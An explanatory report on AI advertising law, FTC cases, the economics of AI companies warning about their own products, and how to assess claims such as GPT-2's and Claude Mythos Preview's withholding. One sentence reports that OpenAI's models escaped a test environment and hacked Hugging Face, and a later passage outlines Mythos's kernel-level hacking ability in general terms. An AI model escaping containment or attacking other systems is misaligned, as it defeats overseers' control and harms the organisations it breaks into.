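Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, among other things. The FTC argued that subscribers could use it to generate large numbers of reviews with no regard for accuracy, and that Rytr had therefore given them the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Rytr accepted an order barring it from offering any service for generating reviews.

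In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December. According to DiResta, the agency concluded that the complaint had never described a violation, because it did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use it to break the law. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, had objected to the case as a commissioner in 2024, warning against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

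The FTC continued with the rest of the sweep. It settled all three earnings cases in 2025 under the new leadership, and DoNotPay's order still stands. The current policy distinguishes a seller's claims about a tool from what customers might do with it. If a company advertises that criminals can't use its voice-imitation software to impersonate people, and they easily can, the FTC can still treat the advertisement as deceptive. Without such a claim, the possibility of fraud is no longer enough for the FTC to act against the company.

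A supplier can still be liable for someone else's deception. In the Cox case, the FTC accused the two smaller firms of providing the means and instrumentalities for deception because they had supplied Cox with misleading sales material. DLA Piper regards this as the traditional use of the doctrine. Critics of the Rytr decision can reasonably reply that a review generator has few honest uses, since a real customer already knows what to write. But people also use such tools to tidy up their own sentences, and the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew which kind of customer it had.

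### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use of deception law. Under its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may deceive users if it steers a model's answers away from what users reasonably expect without telling them. This would apply even if the company did so to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, which the agency names as an example. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the proposal carries out an executive order on state AI laws, and contrasts it with the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities.

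The proposal also affects ordinary advertising. DiResta reports that the FTC would not treat a wrong answer as deceptive in itself, but that a company could be liable for misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are. A company could avoid trouble over steering by disclosing it prominently enough to change what users expect. Small print or a clause in the terms of service would not be enough.

The statement is still a proposal. Public comments closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks such measures, lists the agency as processing them. Several groups want the FTC to drop it:

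- The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting bias in a system makes it less accurate.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, in a post by Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*.
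- Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, an essay for Techdirt, objects that the proposal does not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it conflicts with Supreme Court rulings on free speech.

Sayyed agrees with the proposal on one point, that AI products are not exempt from deception law, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes this. The disagreement is over whether calling a chatbot helpful promises users that nobody has shaped its answers.

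### Self-regulation and other countries

Apple's two cases show that self-regulation can work faster than a lawsuit. Apple removed "Available now" from its website in late March 2025, within weeks of the delay, while buyers will wait until 2027 for any money from the class action. But the National Advertising Division can't order a refund, and it relies on companies to cooperate.

Britain has a similar body, the Advertising Standards Authority, which can tell an advertiser to withdraw a misleading advertisement and publishes its rulings, but cannot fine anyone. It may refer advertisers who persist to public enforcers. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed one of these enforcers, the Competition and Markets Authority, to decide for itself that a company has misled consumers and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC has no comparable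 power to fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement under the FTC Act alone.

Australia's consumer regulator has to go to court to seek penalties, but the maximum for a company has been at least A$50 million per breach since late 2022. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of AI, over how the company added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by hiding a cheaper plan without Copilot. The case is about price and choice, not exaggerated claims about what Copilot can do.

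South Korea's Fair Trade Commission and consumer agency searched more broadly in 2025. They looked through products in online shops and found about twenty suspected cases of AI washing, many of them household appliances with simple automatic functions. Sellers corrected the descriptions. This is a cheap way to deal with small exaggerations that would never justify an American lawsuit, but a seller who only has to edit a web page after being caught has little reason to be careful beforehand.

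### Do the payments deter anyone?

Some of the American cases include an estimate of what buyers lost, which makes it possible to compare the loss with the payment.

| Seller | Estimated loss to buyers | Judgment or settlement | Payable | Payable as share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | About $19 million | $18 million | $50,000 | 0.3% |
| Growth Cave | Nearly $50 million | $48.6 million | Proceeds of a house, cars and accounts | Not known |
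| FBA Machine | Over $15 million | $15.7 million | Part of the judgment | Not known |
| Apple, if approved | About $2.3 billion | $250 million | $250 million | 11% |

The $50,000 that the Air AI defendants had to pay is also about 0.3% of the judgment against them, or less than $3 for each $1,000 that buyers lost. Growth Cave's customers will recover a larger share of their losses, which would be about a tenth if the assets raised $5 million.

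The Apple figure is an estimate by the buyers' side. Their experts calculated that each buyer had overpaid by $61.06, and roughly 37 million phones are eligible. Lake reports that claimants will probably receive at least the full $61.06, which is possible only because most people won't claim. Judging by the published payment scenarios, about $175 million should remain after legal fees and other costs, enough to pay that amount on fewer than three million phones, or about 8% of those eligible. Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $416 billion, so the whole settlement equals a little over five hours of sales.

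A payment deters a calculating seller only if it exceeds the expected gain by enough to offset the chance of not being caught. If the authorities catch one dishonest seller in five, the payment has to be more than five times the gain. None of the payments in these cases comes close to that. The comparison is less useful for Apple, which presumably expected to deliver the features on time rather than profit from their absence. For a company in that position, the lesson is to wait until a feature works before advertising it.

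The law partly explains the small sums. DLA Piper explains that when a case rests only on the FTC Act, as Cox's did, the agency must first win an administrative order and then sue in federal court to get money. Settlements therefore tend to be modest. Air AI and Growth Cave were also accused of breaking specific rules on telemarketing or business opportunities, which give the agency a more direct route to compensation. The sums in those cases were small because the money was gone.

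Bans and court orders may matter more than the sums sellers are ordered to pay. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2026) permanently bans Growth Cave's owners from selling business opportunities, which was how they made their living. It also prohibits them from promising earnings on any product unless they have written proof that the results are typical, which they must show to any customer who asks. The court had frozen their assets three days after the FTC sued, long before the FTC had proved its case. A fraudster may well fear an early asset freeze more than a judgment years later.

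Orders also make a second offence expensive. Each violation of an order like Cox's can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, so a single repeat offence could cost more than Air AI's entire payment. But this penalty applies only to companies already under an order. For others, a first false claim remains fairly cheap unless a regulator freezes the company's assets or buyers bring a class action. Misrepresentation is already illegal, so an order that only forbids it adds little beyond the penalty. Bans are stronger, but they don't help people who have already lost their savings.

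### Are small sellers pursued more than large ones?

The FTC cases covered here are mostly against small or medium-sized companies, and none is against a developer of the leading AI models. Cox Media Group is the best known of these companies. Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses, often very small ones.

The FTC may favour large companies, or it may prefer opponents who can't afford a long fight. The smaller sellers' claims may also have been easier to disprove. "You will earn back your money in 30 days" is easy to disprove, and a large company's lawyers will usually have removed such a sentence before publication. Large companies' AI advertising tends towards phrases that are harder to test. The FTC does pursue large companies over other matters, and Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with it over Prime subscriptions. Thirteen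 cases aren't enough to settle the question without figures for how many complaints the agency received about each kind of seller and how many it dropped.

Private lawyers have the opposite incentive from regulators, because a class action is worth bringing when there are millions of buyers and a defendant who can pay. Apple was therefore an obvious target, and Air AI would have been a poor one. Regulators cover small frauds, while private lawyers cover specific promises broken by large companies. Neither has much reason to pursue a large company whose vague claims lead many people to trust a product slightly too much, because the loss to each person is small and hard to prove.

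## Why a company might publicise the dangers of its own product

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that America's leading AI models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press reporter took up the question of what the companies stand to gain. People have suggested many answers, some cynical and some flattering. Several could be true of one company at once, but each implies different behaviour, so we may be able to tell them apart.

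### Seven possible reasons

Press attention is the simplest reason. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that fear-mongering is "an inexpensive way to get people talking about you or your company". The technology critic Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories about rogue AI impress investors. But Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same warnings in 2013 with no reporter listening, in a long conversation with other people who worried about superintelligence. The blogger Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and that Amodei did not work in technology. So publicity can't be the source of his concern, though it may affect how often Anthropic mentions it.

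The reason critics mention most is that people may infer that a product capable of great harm is also very useful. Serazio connects this with the companies' planned share sales, arguing that investors who pay record prices want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. A company with this motive would publicise dangers that make its product look powerful, such as skill at hacking, and say less about embarrassing ones, such as invented quotations. If companies gave both equal prominence, that would be evidence against this explanation. At present, chief executives talk about catastrophe in speeches, while their companies cover invented quotations on help pages, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

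Admitting a fault can also earn trust, and listeners may then believe other claims they can't check. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The admission risked little, since everyone already knew that AI had not cured cancer. This explanation would look weak if a company revealed a serious fault that no outsider would have found, and lost more customers over it than any gain in trust could win back.

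A warning may partly protect a company from liability, because the company can later argue that the injured person knew the risk. This defence works best when the warning is specific and reaches the person who gets hurt. A speech to the United Nations about the fate of humanity meets neither condition, and could even help a plaintiff show that the company knew its product was dangerous. Liability therefore explains warnings in small print much better than it explains broad claims of danger.

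Warnings may also help a company recruit, a motive that deserves more attention than it gets. Many of the people AI companies want to hire are worried about AI. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to get more priority and over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. An employer who shares their fears can tell them that they will do more good inside the company than outside. This explanation fails if the warnings drive away more people than they attract. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is one case of a worried employee leaving, but a proper test would require figures on accepted job offers and departures.

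A company that warns of its product's dangers can gain influence over regulation. Frightened officials want advice, and the company can steer them towards rules that suit it. If the company supported rules that burdened it more than its rivals, that would be evidence against this motive.

Finally, executives may warn about danger because they believe in it. We should doubt this if they give the warnings only when doing so benefits the company, or if they don't change their own behaviour. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed it. However, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks in 2026 after its models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging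 Face. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. That is a real sacrifice, although the company also had an urgent security problem to fix.

### Disclosure unravelling: silence as bad news

A company may publicise a danger because customers would otherwise assume a worse one. The economic argument for this comes from two 1981 papers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but can be vague. A label reading "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same logic, a box without a label must be empty. Once buyers reason like this, the seller does best to state the exact number, even when it is low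 and the seller has no competitor.

Economists call the process *unravelling* because owners give up secrecy one after another, starting with the fullest box. The owner of a full box of 100 apples labels it, so buyers can infer that an unlabelled box isn't full. The owner of a box of 99 then has a reason to label it too, and so on down.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but can't falsify it. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", assuming anything missing is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to report everything that matters to the buyer.

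Suppose that AI developers test how often their models give dangerous instructions. A developer whose model does so in 1% of tests publishes the figure. Buyers conclude that models without published figures do worse, so a developer with a 2% failure rate publishes as well. Even a developer with a 20% failure rate gains by publishing if buyers would otherwise assume 50%. These developers have a reason to publish even if they are not especially honest or good at marketing.

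Real sellers disclose much less than this, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, treat the reasons as one of the field's key theoretical questions. With AI, several of the model's assumptions look doubtful:

- Grossman needs statements that anyone can verify cheaply after the sale. A diamond's weight qualifies, but a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world does not. A published test result is closer to the diamond, if outsiders can repeat the test. "Our technology could end civilisation" is closer to the doctor.
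- Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Customers mostly don't know which tests a developer ran.
- The seller has to know the truth, and buyers have to know that the seller knows. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. A company with bad results can therefore keep quiet and pass for one that never looked.
- Buyers have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. Most customers will read a summary of a system card at best, so the selection that matters happens there.

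Unravelling thus explains fairly well why developers publish measured faults, but it does little to explain forecasts of disaster, which nobody can check soon enough for the result to be useful.

### Costly signalling: when a false warning would be too expensive

Economists usually analyse claims that buyers can't verify using the model in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In it, an employer can't see how productive an applicant is, but can see how much education the applicant has. One group of workers produces 1 unit of value and the other produces 2. Education adds nothing to their output in this example, but a level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2.

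Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches education level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. At *y*\* = 1.5, the less productive worker would end up with 0.5 and the more productive worker with 1.25. Only the more productive workers then get the education, so the employer was right to pay extra for it. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

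The same reasoning applies to a company that announces that its model is too dangerous to sell and withholds it. In an invented example, two companies could each gain publicity worth $20 million from the announcement and lose $50 million in sales by withholding the model. One has a dangerous model and would lose $100 million through misuse if it released it. The other has an ordinary model with no such risk.

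| $ million, compared with a quiet release | Ordinary model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | +20 | +20 |
| Lost sales | −50 | −50 |
| Misuse losses avoided | 0 | +100 |
| **Total** | **−30** | **+70** |
| **Total if lost sales are only 10** | **+10** | **+110** |

With $50 million in lost sales, only the company with the dangerous model makes the announcement, so the public can believe it. The last row shows what happens if the company withholds the model from the public but sells access to selected customers, who don't misuse it. Lost sales fall to $10 million. The company with the ordinary model now gains $10 million by making the same announcement, so the public can no longer use the announcement to tell which kind of model a company has. With these figures, the announcement distinguishes the two companies only if lost sales are between $20 million and $120 million. Below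 that range both companies make it, and above it neither does.

The example also depends on who pays for the misuse. If the $100 million in harm fell on strangers who could not recover it from the company, the dangerous model's owner would face the same −30 as the ordinary model's owner and would release the model. The signal therefore works only if the law makes companies pay for harm or managers care about it anyway.

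Audiences can also learn from false announcements. If half of all announcements turned out to be false and publicity lost half its value as a result, it would be worth $10 million, the same amount the ordinary company loses in sales. Imitation would then stop being profitable. About half of the warnings the public received would be right, which is better than having no warnings.

Reputation may do more to discourage false alarms. Spence was writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth. The few leading AI companies release models often, so a false alarm can make a company's next announcement less credible. If the ordinary company had a one in four chance of being exposed, a loss of more than $40 million in future credibility would be enough to deter it from raising a false alarm.

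Most danger claims don't involve withholding anything. An essay or an interview requires almost no direct sacrifice from its author. The warnings may still hurt a company indirectly. The investor Gavin Baker complains that Amodei's have turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centres. But the whole industry shares that harm, and a company suffers it whether its warning is true or false, so an outsider can't use it to tell which warnings are true.

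*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking beyond formal commitments to other conduct, such as allowing audits, because the complexity of the work makes the credibility of those commitments hard to judge. An audit comes closer to meeting Spence's condition because it takes an honest company some time and trouble, while a company that has exaggerated also risks exposure.

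### The regulatory-capture argument and the reply

*Regulatory capture*, in its broad sense, means that special interests shape what the state does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the companies they would regulate.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The accusation relies on many costs of regulation being fixed. Suppose a law requires every AI company to spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, so it would spend about 0.015% of its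 revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend a fifth.

Amodei (2025) replies in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic has supported laws that exempt small companies. He cites California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He adds that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption, and that start-ups are among its most important customers.

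Exempting small companies is a good answer to the argument about fixed costs, but it doesn't resolve every concern. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute part of the case. For example, an exemption doesn't help a small company that builds on a large developer's free model if the rules lead that developer to stop giving models away. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for free models.

If safety laws were an easy way for big AI companies to crush small ones, we would expect all the big ones to support them, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly. Anthropic had mixed feelings about a stricter California bill the year before because Amodei thought its precise tests would soon be out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A company that mainly wanted to raise its rivals'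 costs should have preferred the stricter bill, though one that wanted light rules for itself would have objected just as Anthropic did.

Two events in the autumn of 2026 gave the critics more material. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. His criticism is more persuasive because he would presumably profit if Anthropic were part of that oligopoly, though he also co-founded Palantir and has other technology interests. Then someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. The company's head of federal affairs said that congressional offices had wanted to see its published proposals in legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a company that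 circulates a bill is asking for that bill, and that this bill's terms were bad. Companies routinely draft bills for legislators, so distinguishing regulatory capture from ordinary lobbying requires reading the text to see who would bear the costs.

Even a rule that helps large companies may be worth having. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour laws. Chains probably do find these laws easier to follow, but few people would abolish food inspection for that reason. The comparison is a little generous, since anyone with modest savings can open a restaurant and hardly anyone can train a leading AI model, but it does show that a rule can benefit the company that asked for it without being a bad rule.

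Critics of the companies also disagree about what talk of danger achieves. Sacks thinks it leads to too much regulation. Kayser-Bril thinks it led to too little, by distracting European politicians from discrimination and deepfakes while they negotiated the AI Act. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to ABC News about the military use of AI. Both effects are possible in different places, but a critic who alleges a deliberate strategy should say which one the companies wanted.

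### Sincere and profitable at once

A sincere warning can still be good for business. If investors, journalists and recruits reward companies that talk about danger, those companies will grow even if nobody in them intends the warnings as marketing. Ng describes something similar in individuals. People make a mild statement about danger, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. Afterwards they feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. On this account, they sincerely hold the stronger belief, even though they formed it after being rewarded.

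Alexander shows that Amodei worried about AI long before he could profit from it, and that independent experts worry too, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear to sell products. But sales may still influence how loudly they express it, so the evidence proves less than Alexander thinks.

A company's motive for issuing a warning does not make the warning false. Suppose that before hearing any warning you think there is a 10% chance that a company's model is dangerous. If companies with dangerous models always issue a warning and those with ordinary models do so half the time, a warning should raise your estimate to about 18%. If both kinds of company always warn, the warning is not evidence either way and your estimate should stay at 10%. People who dismiss the danger because the company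 gains by mentioning it seem to lower their estimate to zero, which the warning does not justify. The sensible response to a self-interested warning is to look for other evidence.

The people who deny the danger have financial interests too. Sacks and Baker are investors, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Ng lists the reasons for fear-mongering but concludes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about the policies.

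### Why tobacco companies did the opposite

AI companies announce the risks of their products, whereas the tobacco and nuclear power industries played theirs down. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. According to Kayser-Bril, they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the standard defence of industries in trouble.

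The comparison with cigarettes shows that talking about danger is an unusual choice for a business, but not that it must be a trick, because the products create different incentives. A cigarette that causes more cancer is not a better cigarette, but an AI system that is better at finding weaknesses in software is more useful to the people who defend software. The harm from smoking also falls largely on the customer, who can avoid most of it by quitting. If AI threatens everyone, cancelling a subscription doesn't make a customer safer, so a warning about extinction gives them little reason to cancel.

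The evidence also differs. Tobacco companies cast doubt on harm that had already happened and that outside scientists had measured, whereas the most serious AI warnings are about the future, and many outside scientists share them.

Companies can still use the old strategy of disputing the evidence when their products are accused of causing harm now. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. An AI company could make the same argument about harm its chatbot may be causing today while warning the public about human extinction.

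## How to judge a claim that a model is too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI described a text-writing model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version because it feared misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, to selected organisations only. In December 2026 the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and they kept the details secret. Some people saw each announcement as a responsible warning, and others saw it as an advertisement. Hardly any of them could examine the model or the discovery, so they argued about the company's motives. Those motives don't determine whether the claim is true, but outsiders can check several other things.

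### What the critics say

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about academics and journalists rather than companies, because they accepted the sellers' claim that a technology would transform everything and only changed the verdict from wonderful to terrible. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a commentary on a 2024 essay by Vinsel, describes a related complaint that critical researchers prefer studying the latest hyped technology to studying things that hurt people now. If this is right, a company only has to announce a danger for its opponents to spread the claim that its product is powerful.

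The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings are "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Ball objects in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry sets the terms of the debate. Ball argues that it has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it. This criticism applies even if the leaders are sincere.

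Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, uses the term "doom trolling" for AI companies that "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause" while acting as if they were helpless (quoted from the New York Times in Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*). In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares an Anthropic report on AI that improves itself with an imaginary paper in which Ford warns that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and regrets that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and use everything they have to stop the others, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.

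Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, has criticized how Anthropic promotes Mythos. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports him saying that "fear-based marketing" was probably the best way to justify leaving AI to a trusted few. He summed up the sales pitch as "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head", followed by an offer of a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. Altman has himself warned of AI's dangers. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* cites a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and Amodei both signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman could still be right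 about Mythos, but a competitor's accusation is no better evidence than the seller's own claims.

### The reply

Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Ball reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has left Google, told the BBC in September 2026 that a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed the 2023 statement, as well as executives. But the concern of people with nothing to sell is weak evidence for a claim about a particular unreleased model, which most of them haven't seen.

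Employees have seen more, and some have left. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back such shares. Someone who accepts a loss like that to speak probably means what he says. He could still be wrong, and Ball reasonably complains that reporters hardly asked where the insiders' estimates came from.

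Newport's dilemma leaves out a third position. A company may believe that others will build the technology anyway, and that disaster is less likely if a careful company stays in the race. The comparison with Ford doesn't cover this case, because Ford can prevent more of its trucks from catching fire by no longer making them, but if Anthropic stops, OpenAI, Google and their Chinese competitors will continue. If Anthropic put the chance of catastrophe at 10% with it in the race and 12% without it, it could consistently build the technology and warn about it. But this argument depends on the two estimates, and the company supplies both. Because they also support the course that makes its owners rich, Newport has reason to be suspicious even though the dilemma fails.

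Outsiders have also confirmed some danger claims, including parts of the Mythos and cryptography announcements. These claims are all fairly narrow, such as that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw. No test can confirm a 10% chance of extinction in advance. A company that was right about software flaws deserves only a little more attention when it forecasts catastrophe, because the two kinds of claim need different evidence.

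### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Bender also argues that the companies are telling the public to "look over here" instead of at environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. This objection could hold even if the danger were real.

Swoboda and colleagues, a group of philosophers and other researchers, broke the argument into explicit steps to test it. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from harm that AI causes now. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

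Swoboda and colleagues find weak links throughout the argument. Funding for generative AI grew to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, where they played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. The researchers conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they grant there may be some trade-offs.

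Their conclusion is a little stronger than their evidence. The lack of proof for a cause doesn't show that there isn't one, and their evidence that attention to present harms has held up comes largely from search trends and the funding of AI ethics groups. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk. The California example is also out of date. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk after all, SB 53. Two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots, which addresses present harm, so the legislature evidently had time for both.

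Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this more directly with three survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate problems, or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm. In every group, people worried more about immediate harm than about catastrophe.

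This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about officials negotiating a law with a deadline, who are the people critics such as Kayser-Bril have in mind. Their time is limited, and an online survey doesn't measure how they spend it. A defender of the distraction argument would do better to count committee hearings, enforcement staff and research grants. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only show that companies should talk less about a danger, not whether the danger exists.

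### Six questions to ask

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release has usually published something outsiders can examine, even if they can't use the model.

1. **Is the claimed ability specific?** "It can break into a fully updated web browser" may turn out to be false, and other people would notice. "It poses unprecedented risks" can't fail in this way.
2. **Who outside the company has tested it?** The best testers had the model itself, chose their own tasks and were free to publish an unflattering result. A quotation from a launch partner is worth much less.
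3. **Does the company give error rates?** A model that finds 100 real flaws in 200 reports is a remarkable tool, but one that finds 100 in 100,000 reports will waste its users' time. An announcement that mentions only the 100 fits both.
4. **What did withholding cost?** A sacrifice is informative only if a company with an ordinary model would not have found it worth making.
5. **Who received paid access?** Selling to a few large customers may be sensible caution, and it may also be a profitable way to launch an expensive product.
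6. **What happened after wider release?** If nothing went wrong, the danger may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. It helps to find out what they did with the time.

### GPT-2: a weak danger claim about a real trend

OpenAI's announcement was more careful than its later reputation suggests. The company withheld the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", described the decision as an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. Headline writers did the most to popularise the phrase "too dangerous to release".

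The claim was fairly specific. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It also estimated that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. But text can be reasonable without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI had not yet measured how well the model deceived people.

OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November 2019. Meanwhile, it worked with several universities, including Cornell, where researchers asked people to rate how credible they found the text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size, which OpenAI had published in August, scored 6.72. By the autumn, OpenAI was withholding very little. Two recent graduates of Brown University had also built their own copy of the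 full model that August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and put it online.

OpenAI was not yet selling language models, so withholding GPT-2 lost it almost no sales, and nobody paid for privileged access. The main drawback was that the decision irritated researchers, many of whom thought the company was seeking attention.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak evidence of safety, since good machine-written text is hard to detect, but nobody has since traced a serious harm to the nine months before that release. The alarm about GPT-2 looks exaggerated, though the forecast about the technology was better, because later models did make fake articles and convincing scam messages very cheap to produce. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so when his own company restricted a model in 2026, sceptics could cite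 GPT-2 as a precedent.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a specific claim with outside support

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were much easier to test. Neowin reports that the company said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a guide to the hundreds of pages Anthropic published, describes one of the more alarming results. The model worked out how to build web pages that could write to the kernel, the most protected part of an operating system, of any fully updated computer that visited them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says these skills came from general improvements, without special training in hacking.

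The guide also says that Mythos Preview "saturates" the existing tests of hacking ability, meaning that it scores too high for them to measure. This limits the evidence, though it also sounds like a boast. A saturated test shows that a model can answer the test's hardest questions, but not how much more it can do.

Experts hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. If the 198 were a random sample, the true figure would lie between about 84% and 93%. Anthropic partly extrapolated its figure of "thousands" of flaws from such checks. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws at the time of the announcement, and Anthropic couldn't safely describe the rest, so readers had to take most of the number on trust.

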